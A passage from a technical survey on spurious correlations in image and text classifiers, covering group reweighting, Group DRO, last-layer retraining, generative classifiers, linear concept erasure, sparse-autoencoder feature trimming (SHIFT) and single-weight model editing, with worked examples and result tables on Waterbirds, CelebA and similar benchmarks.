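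Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds that leaves 224 pictures, less than 5% of the data. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that simple reweighting and subsampling matched the best specialized methods of the time. Both were also faster to train and had no extra settings to tune.

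A developer without group labels can still balance the classes, but whether this helps depends on the dataset. In Waterbirds, about 95% of each class appears on its usual background, so reweighting the classes doesn't change how well the background predicts the label. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures. Blond is also the rarer class, so balancing the classes gives blond men more weight.

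Even with better labels, weights can have little effect on a large network. It can fit every training example, and once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 21.4 changes very little. Weighting also adds no new examples of birds to the training data.

### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Equal weights do not guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, sets the weights according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Sagawa and colleagues introduced this version for deep networks together with the Waterbirds data. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$. The objective is

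$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first raises the weight $q_g$ of groups with a high loss, and the second takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g(\theta)}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta_q L_h(\theta)}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

Suppose all four group weights start at 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. The losses are 0.1 and 0.2 on the two majority groups, 1 on landbirds on water, and 2 on waterbirds on land. After one step, the weight of waterbirds on land is 0.28. If the losses stayed the same for 20 steps, it would be 0.84. But the losses change as the network improves, and the weight shifts toward whichever group then has the highest loss.

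Group DRO initially had the same trouble with networks that fit everything, because a model with no training loss has no worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped their networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights (10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds) or by stopping training early. Worst-group test accuracies, in per cent:

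| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The restrictions made ERM worse on the rare groups. A network that cannot fit every example must misclassify some, and under ERM those errors fall on the rare groups. With the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the training examples in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. So neither the new objective nor the restriction was enough alone. With early stopping, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by only one to three points.

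Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group still fell by 15.4 points from training to test, while accuracy on the largest fell by 1.0. One refinement adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest.

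Group DRO protects only the groups it is told about. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of the population contains some group whose omission has one of two results. Either ERM already solves the Group DRO problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem has a higher loss on the missing group than ERM has. The theorem shows only that such harm is possible. In their experiments on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is the mention of identities such as "Muslim", they told Group DRO about one identity at a time. Worst-group accuracy over all identities was between 62.9% and 66.7%, still well above the 48.0% of ERM.

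### Refitting only the head

Labelling every training example is expensive, and balance may not be necessary while the network learns its features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes Deep Feature Reweighting, which trains a network with ERM, freezes the representation, and fits a new last layer on a small dataset with equally sized groups. For a ResNet-50 with two classes, this last step refits about 4,100 of some 26 million parameters.

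A made-up example shows why this can work. Imagine a representation with just two readings, one of the bird, which is right 90% of the time, and one of the background, which is always right about the background. The classes are equally common, the background matches the label in 95% of training examples, and the bird reading's mistakes are random. The best head weights each reading by its log-odds of agreeing with the label:

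$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.9 \ \text{ for the background}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.2 \ \text{ for the bird}.$$

When the readings disagree, the prediction follows the background, so accuracy is 100% in the majority groups and 0% in the minority groups. On balanced data, the weight on the background becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and accuracy is 90% in every group, although the representation has not changed. Average accuracy on data like the original training data falls from 95% to 90%.

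On Waterbirds, the refitted network reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%, slightly above the best published figure for Group DRO, although it used group labels only for the small refitting set. This changed how people understood the problem, because if refitting the head is enough, then the ERM network had already learned to recognize the bird but was giving it too little weight. However, the background stays in the representation, so refitting the head does not remove the spurious feature from the network.

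### Guessing at the groups

The next step was to do without group labels in training altogether. *Just Train Twice* relies on the observation that a network trained briefly gets the majority groups right and the minority groups wrong. Its first stage trains a network with ERM for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples it misclassifies, the error set $E$. The second stage trains a new network with those examples counted $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

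$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

If the first network used only the background, $E$ would contain exactly the 240 minority pictures, and counting each one 19 times would give them as much weight as the other 4,555. The first stage must stop early, because a network that has fitted all the training data makes no errors, so $E$ would be empty.

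Across four datasets, *Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM and closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, but average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. It also did much better than an older approach that minimizes the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. That approach reselects these examples at every step, whereas *Just Train Twice* selects its examples once.

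*Just Train Twice* still needs group labels for choosing when to stop the first stage and how large to make $\lambda_{\text{up}}$. The original experiments chose both by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with labelled groups. When Gourabathina and colleagues instead used worst-class accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.2%, compared with the published 86.7% and with 69.1% for ERM. On CelebA it was 48.3%, below ERM's 57.6%. On a registry of heart patients, with groups defined by age and sex, it was 67.2%, compared with 93.3% for ERM. Idrissi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, that group labels matter much more for choosing between models than for training them.

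Two recent methods try to remove this last dependence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for the groups in the representation of a trained network. They compute the average representation of each class and check which average each example is closest to. A waterbird on land lies closer to the landbird average if the network represents the background strongly enough. In their simplified model, where the core feature has strength 1, the spurious feature strength $B$, and the two agree in a share $\rho$ of examples, this separates the groups perfectly if

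$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1.$$

At $\rho = 0.95$, the spurious feature needs to be only about 5% stronger than the core one. The method then gives both parts of each class equal say in a new average, rescales the representation to bring examples closer to it, and refits the head on equal numbers from the two parts. This takes seconds. Li, Liu and colleagues compare the result with published figures for the older methods (worst-group accuracy, in per cent):

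| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Sample clustering | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |

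In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature. The clustering method does remarkably well for one without group labels. But it learned its rescaling on validation data, and in Waterbirds half of the validation birds stand on the wrong background. The 91.1% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would find counterexamples if they made up only 5% of the data.

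Gourabathina and colleagues propose a different method, MARLA, which sets aside a fifth of the training data. For Waterbirds, that fifth would contain about 11 waterbirds on land. MARLA uses an ERM network trained on the rest to estimate the probability that the network misclassifies each held-out example. It then finds the few directions in the representation along which these likely errors vary most, and corrects the head only along those. Without group labels, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. Correcting the whole head instead gave 82.0% on Waterbirds, so restricting the correction to a few directions matters when counterexamples are this scarce.

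### When the rare groups are missing

All of these methods need some counterexamples. If no waterbird in the training data stands on land, the reweighting formula divides by zero, and a first network that relies on the background makes no mistakes that reveal this reliance.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) addresses this case with pairs of pictures that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same bird on water and on land. Each training step starts with a corrective update, which moves the network towards giving both pictures in a pair the same internal scores for each class. This update also keeps different classes apart, so that the network doesn't learn to treat all pictures alike. An ordinary update on the classification task follows. If the network still classifies the two pictures differently in too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary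 update to a fraction of the size of the corrective one.

They tested the method on Waterbirds-100, a version in which every training bird appears on its usual background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% to 86.3% with 124 pairs, and reached 83.9% with only 40. The best earlier method in their comparison, which uses language to direct the network's attention to the bird, reached 56.7%. When they reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 86.7%.

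The pairs do supply what the training data lack, since one picture in each shows a bird on the wrong background, but the method's achievement is needing so few. Pairs are easy to make when someone can cut out a bird and paste it onto another background, but harder to make with faces. For CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change a person's gender while keeping the hair colour, but the edits often changed the hair as well. Worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, better than ERM's 47.8% but below the published 81.1% of *Just Train Twice*, which needs no pairs.

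### Changing the training and leaving the data alone

Two recent results suggest that changing how a network learns from the same unbalanced data helps more than it would if scarcity were the whole problem.

Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained with a larger learning rate, the size of each gradient step, relied less on spurious features. This held for several architectures on artificial data, CelebA and Waterbirds. Their explanation is that large steps make the network confident early, while it is still using the spurious features. The usual loss is large for confident mistakes and close to zero for confident correct answers.

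Suppose 5% of the examples in a batch contradict the shortcut, and the network follows the shortcut on all of them. If its outputs favour the chosen class by a log-odds of 1, the loss is 0.31 on each correct example and 1.31 on each wrong one, so the counterexamples account for 18% of the total. If the log-odds are 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.007, and the counterexamples account for 97.5%. By making the network more confident, a large learning rate can therefore produce something close to group reweighting without anyone knowing the groups. The highest share of the loss that counterexamples reached during training correlated strongly with final accuracy, which supports the explanation without proving it. Barsbey and colleagues do not claim a complete theory. A learning rate that is too large also makes training fail.

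Generative classifiers depart further from ordinary training, in which a classifier learns the probability of a label given the picture, $p(y \mid x)$. They learn the probability of a picture given the label, $p(x \mid y)$, and pick the label for which $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ is highest. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a bird as a waterbird or a landbird, they add noise to the picture, have the model remove it once given each label, and choose the label that gives the smaller error.

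They trained all the networks from scratch and used no group labels, even for tuning. These are the worst-group accuracies, except for Camelyon17, the tissue slides, where the figure is accuracy on an unseen hospital:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2 | 50.5 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9 | 42.1 | 65.8 | 55.6 |
| Class balancing | 31.6 | 68.9 | 78.3 | 58.1 |
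| Generative classifier | 79.4 | 69.4 | 90.8 | 61.4 |

The class balancing row represents last-layer retraining, which amounts to retraining on balanced classes when there are no group labels. Class balancing helps on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, as the earlier arithmetic suggests.

Li, Kumar and Pathak trace the advantage of generative classifiers to the majority examples, which agree with the shortcut. Once the shortcut fits these examples, an ordinary network learns little more from them, an effect called gradient starvation. A generative model must model the whole image, including the bird, so it keeps learning from all of them. Consistent with this, the gradient from majority examples in CivilComments soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one. Adding the task of modelling the text to an ordinary classifier did not help; worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared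 with 35.7% without it. Using larger ordinary networks on Waterbirds did not help either.

This weakens the claim that rare groups are the underlying cause of the problem. The common groups contain thousands of birds, and ordinary training stops learning from them too soon. But generative classifiers also have drawbacks. On CivilComments their average accuracy was 79.8%, against 90.6% for ERM. In a simplified setting, they avoided the spurious feature when the core feature was very consistent within each class, but did worse than ordinary classifiers when the core feature was noisier. They also need many passes through a large network to classify one image, which their developers say takes too much computation to be practical.

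### Whether the network learns the core feature at all

*Just Train Twice* assumes that networks learn the spurious feature first. Last-layer retraining assumes that they learn the core feature too, even if they barely use it. A theorem from June 2026 supports the first assumption and shows when the second can fail.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer, trained by ordinary gradient steps on fresh examples. Each input is made of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers: +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number predicts the label on its own, which makes this feature hard to learn. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are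 noise.

By the theorem, if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, the trained network is almost always right on the majority examples and almost always wrong on the minority ones. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

Early in training, both features grow exponentially, but the spurious one has a head start that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The network soon classifies the majority examples confidently, and they stop contributing to the gradient. From then on the two features compete, because the stronger the spurious feature becomes, the more slowly the core feature grows. The spurious feature's own growth in each step is roughly proportional to

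$$1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}},$$

where $\bar\gamma$ measures how confidently the network follows the shortcut. This reaches zero at $\bar\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is about 2.9 if 5% of examples are counterexamples. Beyond that point the counterexamples push the spurious feature back down. If they are rare enough, training ends before the network gets there.

The outcome can be different if $\lambda$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but in simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough $\lambda$, the network did eventually learn XOR. Some neurons then carried the core feature and others the spurious one, which did not disappear. In a simplified version with one neuron, the core feature grows at the rate

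$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is 0.28 with 5% counterexamples and 0.09 with 1%, so the network needs about three times as long to learn the core feature with 1%.

The result supports *Just Train Twice*, because the network does learn the spurious feature first. But the first stage has to run long enough for that feature to dominate, or the mistakes will have little to do with the groups. Whether last-layer retraining works depends on the share of counterexamples. With a fixed share, the simulations suggest that the network has neurons for the core feature and that a new head can give them more weight. Under the conditions of the theorem, the core feature has hardly grown beyond its random starting value, so a head retrained on balanced data has almost nothing to work with.

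The theorem also strengthens the case for balancing groups early in training. Reweighting or subsampling from the start raises the effective $\lambda$ while the features are still forming, whereas refitting the head happens after they have formed. How much this matters for photographs is uncertain. The theorem covers a small network that starts from random values, while the published results for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA come from networks first trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, including many of birds. For those networks, refitting the head has worked about as well as Group DRO.

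## The view that the feature should be removed from the network

Reweighting and refitting the head cannot help if the core and spurious features always predict the same label, for example if every pneumonia scan in a dataset comes from one hospital and every healthy scan from another. A doctor would still know that a metal token in the corner of an X-ray is not a sign of pneumonia. Supporters of a third view think this knowledge is enough reason for a developer to find and remove whatever in the trained network carries the feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argue that such a signal is a problem because nobody intended the model to use it, however well it predicts the label.

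Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, point out that people usually discover a model's reliance on a spurious feature after deployment, when the user may be unable to retrain it. A small edit could still repair the model without changing the rest of what it learned. This can work only if the network learned the core feature, as last-layer retraining suggests it often does, and if it stores the two features separately enough that removing one leaves the other intact.

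### What there is to unlearn

Research on unlearning grew mostly out of privacy law. If a patient withdraws consent, a hospital may have to remove the influence of her scans from a model it has already trained. Exact unlearning means retraining without the data, by some method that takes less computation than starting again. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model until it is hard to distinguish from one that was never trained on the data. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) takes the approximate approach. It uses the gradient reversal of domain-adversarial training to adjust the representation so that a classifier can no longer tell the examples to forget from held-out examples of the same distribution.

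The target in that case is a set of samples. In class unlearning, the target is a category, such as ducks, which the model should stop recognizing while staying accurate on everything else. *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* targets a whole domain, such as sketches, and suppresses recognition of every class in it. Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, asks whether forgetting a class in one domain spreads to the same class in other domains. In concept unlearning, the target is a property, and unlearning succeeds when nobody can read that property from the representation any more. In association unlearning, the target is the link between a property and a label.

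The Waterbirds dataset shows why the goal with a spurious feature should be to stop it from affecting the prediction. No small set of samples is responsible for the link between water and waterbirds, because 4,555 training pictures support it. Removing their influence would leave 240 pictures in which the background always predicts the wrong label. Unlearning the class "waterbird" would destroy the task. Unlearning the concept "water" would work if it were complete, since a prediction cannot depend on information that the representation lacks. But this removes more than the developer needs to, and it may also remove information about the bird.

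### Linear concept erasure

The simplest way to remove a concept assumes that the network encodes it as a direction in the space of representations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, list a series of such methods going back to 2016, including R-LACE and LEACE. A basic version takes the average representation $\mu_{\text{water}}$ of pictures with water and the average $\mu_{\text{land}}$ of pictures with land, and removes the direction that separates them:

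$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{land}}}{\|\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{land}}\|}, \qquad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Here $h$ is the original representation and $h'$ is the edited one. The subtraction sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to zero and leaves the components orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. Afterwards, the two averages both equal $\mu'$.

This has a provable consequence. Suppose someone trains a linear probe on $h'$ to recover the background $z$, with a convex loss such as the usual logistic one. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss on each kind of background satisfies

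$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot h' + b,\ z)\,\big|\,z\big] \ \geq\ \ell(w \cdot \mu' + b,\ z).$$

The right side is the loss of a predictor that gives every picture the same score, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than one that ignores the representation.

The guarantee holds for linear predictors, at one layer, on the distribution that supplied the averages. A nonlinear predictor may still identify the background. If some coordinate of $h'$ is 0 for every land picture, and −1 or +1 with equal probability for water pictures, both averages are 0, but a layer that computes the absolute value separates the two perfectly. Erasing a concept in the middle of a network therefore doesn't guarantee that later layers can't recover it. In a new domain, the averages may differ again. The guarantee also covers loss, not accuracy. If the coordinate is 0 for land, and for water is −1 with probability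 0.9 and +9 otherwise, both averages are 0, but a cut-off at −0.5 still identifies the background 95% of the time when land and water pictures are equally common.

Removing the direction can also damage the core feature. Take a two-dimensional representation, with $c = \pm 1$ for waterbirds and landbirds and $a = \pm 1$ for water and land:

$$h = c\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + a\,(0,\ 1) + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. If birds and backgrounds are balanced, the averages for water and land differ only in the second coordinate. Erasure removes that coordinate and leaves $0.8c$ plus noise, so a head that reads the sign is right 94.5% of the time in every group. Had the bird direction been at right angles to the background, at $(1, 0)$, the figure would be 97.7%. In general, if the two unit directions have cosine $\rho$, the bird signal shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$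 of its original size. At $\rho = 0.9$ accuracy falls to 80.8%, and at $\rho = 1$ nothing of the bird is left.

Estimating $v$ from unbalanced data causes a second kind of damage, even when the directions are perpendicular. Suppose the classes are equally common and 95% of birds stand on their usual background. Water pictures then mostly contain waterbirds, so the difference between the averages is $(1.8,\ 2)$, which points almost as much towards the bird as towards the water. Removing this direction leaves a signal of about $0.07c$ for birds on their usual background and $1.41c$ for the others.

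| Data used to find the direction | Accuracy on usual backgrounds | Accuracy on unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 95% on the usual background | 55.9% | 99.8% |

After erasure, the network does worst on the groups that were common in training. If every bird appeared on its usual background, erasure would remove all the signal about the label from data like the training set. A developer can avoid this by estimating the background direction from pictures that carry no information about the label, such as empty landscapes. For many spurious features, no such pictures exist, and the developer has to find another way to separate the spurious feature from the one that defines the label inside the network.

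### SHIFT: letting a person judge the features

Marks and colleagues propose such a method, called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on the hard case just described, using a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies. In the training set every professor was male and every nurse female, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The classifier was a linear head on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

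SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an internal vector $x$ of the model as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one input. The last term is what the dictionary does not capture. Dictionary features more often have one recognizable meaning than single neurons, which tend to respond to many unrelated things. Marks and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features for each of the main components of every layer.

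The method then has four steps, the first of which is to find the features that matter to the classifier. Marks and colleagues estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each feature $f_i$ to zero. Zeroing every feature separately would take too long, so they approximated the change from gradients, averaged over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. This step left 67 features.

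Second, a person inspected each of the 67 features, using the passages from general web text that most activate it and the words whose probability changes most when it is off. Some features, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The person judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to telling professors from nurses. Third, Marks and colleagues switched those 55 off by fixing their activations at zero. The fourth step, which is optional, refits the classifier on the same biased biographies to recover any accuracy lost in the third.

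They measured the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" in the table below is how often the prediction matches the person's gender if we read "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that doesn't depend on gender scores 50% there. All figures are in per cent:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
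| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitting | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier had learned mostly gender. After SHIFT, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although gender and profession were perfectly correlated in its own training data. Selecting features by human judgement gave the same average accuracy as selecting them with gender labels from the balanced set, and higher accuracy on the worst-performing group. The same procedure failed at an earlier stage with neurons, because hardly any of them had a meaning that a person could judge.

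Refitting the head is a useful check. Gender still predicts the label perfectly in the biased biographies, so a new head could have relied on gender again if it were still easy to extract from the representation. Agreement with gender fell instead, which is some evidence that SHIFT had removed most of the gender information a linear head could use. Testing whether the removal lasts requires more than this check.

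The demonstration is small, with one pair of professions and a model that was very small even by 2024 standards. SHIFT also needs trained autoencoders. The ones used in the demonstration left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained, and a person can't inspect features that are missing from the autoencoders' dictionary.

### Other autoencoders and other judges

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used SHIFT to compare autoencoders. They score each one by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

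$$S = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{original}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy on the intended task and the ideal classifier trains directly on that task. By this measure the original SHIFT result comes to (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, before refitting.

On Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, newer kinds of autoencoder did better than the standard kind, and one autoencoder at one layer was often enough, whereas Marks and colleagues had needed many. The automated judge agreed only moderately with human ratings, scoring 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it tended to miss real connections. Choosing features with a probe for the spurious signal, instead of the judge, ranked the autoencoders similarly. The probe is faster but requires labels for the spurious feature, which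 SHIFT was supposed to do without.

How much depends on the dictionary became clearer when Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, repeated the biography experiment with specialized autoencoders. Starting from five biographies, they retrieved eight million words and word fragments of similar text and trained the existing autoencoders further on them. They also cut each dictionary to an eighth of its size to see what happens when features are missing. The results before refitting, in per cent:

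| Autoencoder | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Specialized | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary, cut to an eighth | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Specialized, cut to an eighth | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |

Refitting the head did not help with the reduced ordinary dictionary, and agreement with gender stayed at 68.8%. Because features were missing from the dictionary, information about gender remained in the network, and the new head still used it. The gain of 12.5 points between the first two rows is harder to interpret, because Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels from the balanced set to choose which features to switch off, whereas the figures in the first row are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with a human judge. After refitting, the difference between the two autoencoders shrinks to half a point.

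Ordinary autoencoders have particular difficulty with gender because their activations cannot be negative, so a single feature cannot stand for "male" when positive and "female" when negative. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that this restriction splits an opposed pair into separate features or loses one side of it. Switching off only the female feature would therefore leave the male one in use. The paper's own autoencoder keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, and some of its features respond positively to "man" and negatively to "woman". On steering and probing tasks in four language models, it did about as well as using the difference between two labelled averages, the same direction as in the erasure example. That method had often beaten earlier autoencoders.

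### Editing CLIP without data

All of these methods run data through the network to find the feature. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (March 2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, instead located background features from the weights alone. They worked on an open version of CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into one space. CLIP can classify a bird as a waterbird or a landbird without any training on birds, by checking which description lies closer to the picture.

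CLIP's image network contains attention heads, units that copy information from one part of the picture to another. A matrix in each head determines what it copies. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where each part reads the direction $u_i$ from its input, writes the direction $v_i$ to its output, and does so with strength $\sigma_i$. Because pictures and words share a space, Gentile and colleagues could describe each output direction as a mixture of a few phrases from a large vocabulary. They preferred phrases that match the direction closely and also resemble each other. One direction came out as a mixture of "ocean beach", "surf culture" and places in southern California. A language model picked the directions that concern backgrounds, and the edit sets their $\sigma_i$ to zero.

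On Waterbirds, removing the chosen directions raised overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% and worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of random directions slightly lowered both, so the choice of directions matters. Removing whole attention heads, an older approach, gave 81.8% and 68.0%, so removing directions instead added only a little.

The developer has to know the spurious feature and the task, but needs no pictures or labels. An imbalance in a dataset therefore can't make the edit confuse birds with backgrounds, as happened with linear erasure in the example above. The edit can still confuse them if one direction carries both. Much of the problem also remains after the edit, with the worst group still 12 points below the overall figure. One possible reason is that Gentile and colleagues edited only attention heads, while the other main component of each layer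 can also carry background information.

### A spurious feature as a fictitious class

Hakemi and colleagues make the smallest edit, changing a single weight in the head. They adapt a method for class unlearning by treating the spurious feature as a "fictitious class" hidden inside the real ones. Under this approach, a water background is a class that the network can recognize but was not trained to predict.

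To find the right weight, they copy the network, give the copy a new head, and train only this head to recognize the feature, for example to distinguish water from land. They then score each connection into the head. The score is high if the connection carries strong activations and strong gradients for the fictitious class, with an adjustment for how many other classes use it. The top-scoring connection is the one to change in the original network. If $w$ is the weight vector of the affected output and $w_j$ the chosen weight, its new value is

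$$w_j' = -\frac{\|w\|^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}.$$

If $w = (2, 1)$, the first weight changes from 2 to −(5 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1. Hakemi and colleagues describe a class boundary by its weights followed by −1, so the old boundary is $(2, 1, -1)$ and the new one is $(-1, 1, -1)$. Their dot product is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so the boundaries are perpendicular.

The formula reverses the sign of the connection's weight rather than setting it to zero, so a connection that used to count towards "waterbird" now counts against it. In a head with thousands of weights, the new value can also be far larger than any of the others. Hakemi and colleagues therefore move the weight only part of the way, to $r\,w_j' + (1-r)\,w_j$, with a rate $r$ between 0 and 1. In the small example, $r = 2/3$ brings the weight to exactly zero. They consider this control an advantage, because a background can be a helpful clue and a developer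 may want to weaken its influence without removing it.

The edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift. In MetaShift, the training cats appear with sofas and beds, the training dogs with benches and bikes, and all the test animals with shelves. The Waterbirds accuracy is slightly higher than that of last-layer retraining, which is remarkable for a change to one weight. The fact that the new boundary is perpendicular to the old one does not explain this result, because the old boundary depended on the bird as well as the background. Much of the improvement must come from the choice of connection and of $r$.

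Both choices require more knowledge than the claim of "no group annotations" suggests. The copied network for CelebA was trained on 202,599 images with gender labels, essentially the entire dataset. To choose $r$, Hakemi and colleagues raise it until average accuracy drops too much or a different group becomes the worst, and detecting that change in the worst group requires knowing the groups.

They also tested a case where the features overlap, by training a network to separate even from odd digits and then trying to make it forget one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, and they think this is because 3 has no features that 8 lacks. They needed a rate five times as high for CelebA as for Waterbirds, and plots of the representations showed that gender and hair colour were more entangled in CelebA than birds and backgrounds were in Waterbirds.

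### A teacher that learns from the student's mistakes

Unlike the single-weight edit, other methods called "unlearning" act during training, so they cannot repair a finished model. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) trains two networks in parallel on the same batches. The "student" trains normally and can learn shortcuts. The "teacher" learns the same task but is penalized for relying on the same parts of the input as the student.

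To compare the two, they compute how much each network's output changes with each part of the input. Call these gradients $g_s$ for the student and $g_t$ for the teacher, and let $\mathcal{N}$ rescale a gradient so that its largest entry has size 1. The teacher's loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)\,\big\|\mathcal{N}(-g_s) - \mathcal{N}(g_t)\big\|^2.$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second is small if the teacher's gradients are the opposite of the student's.

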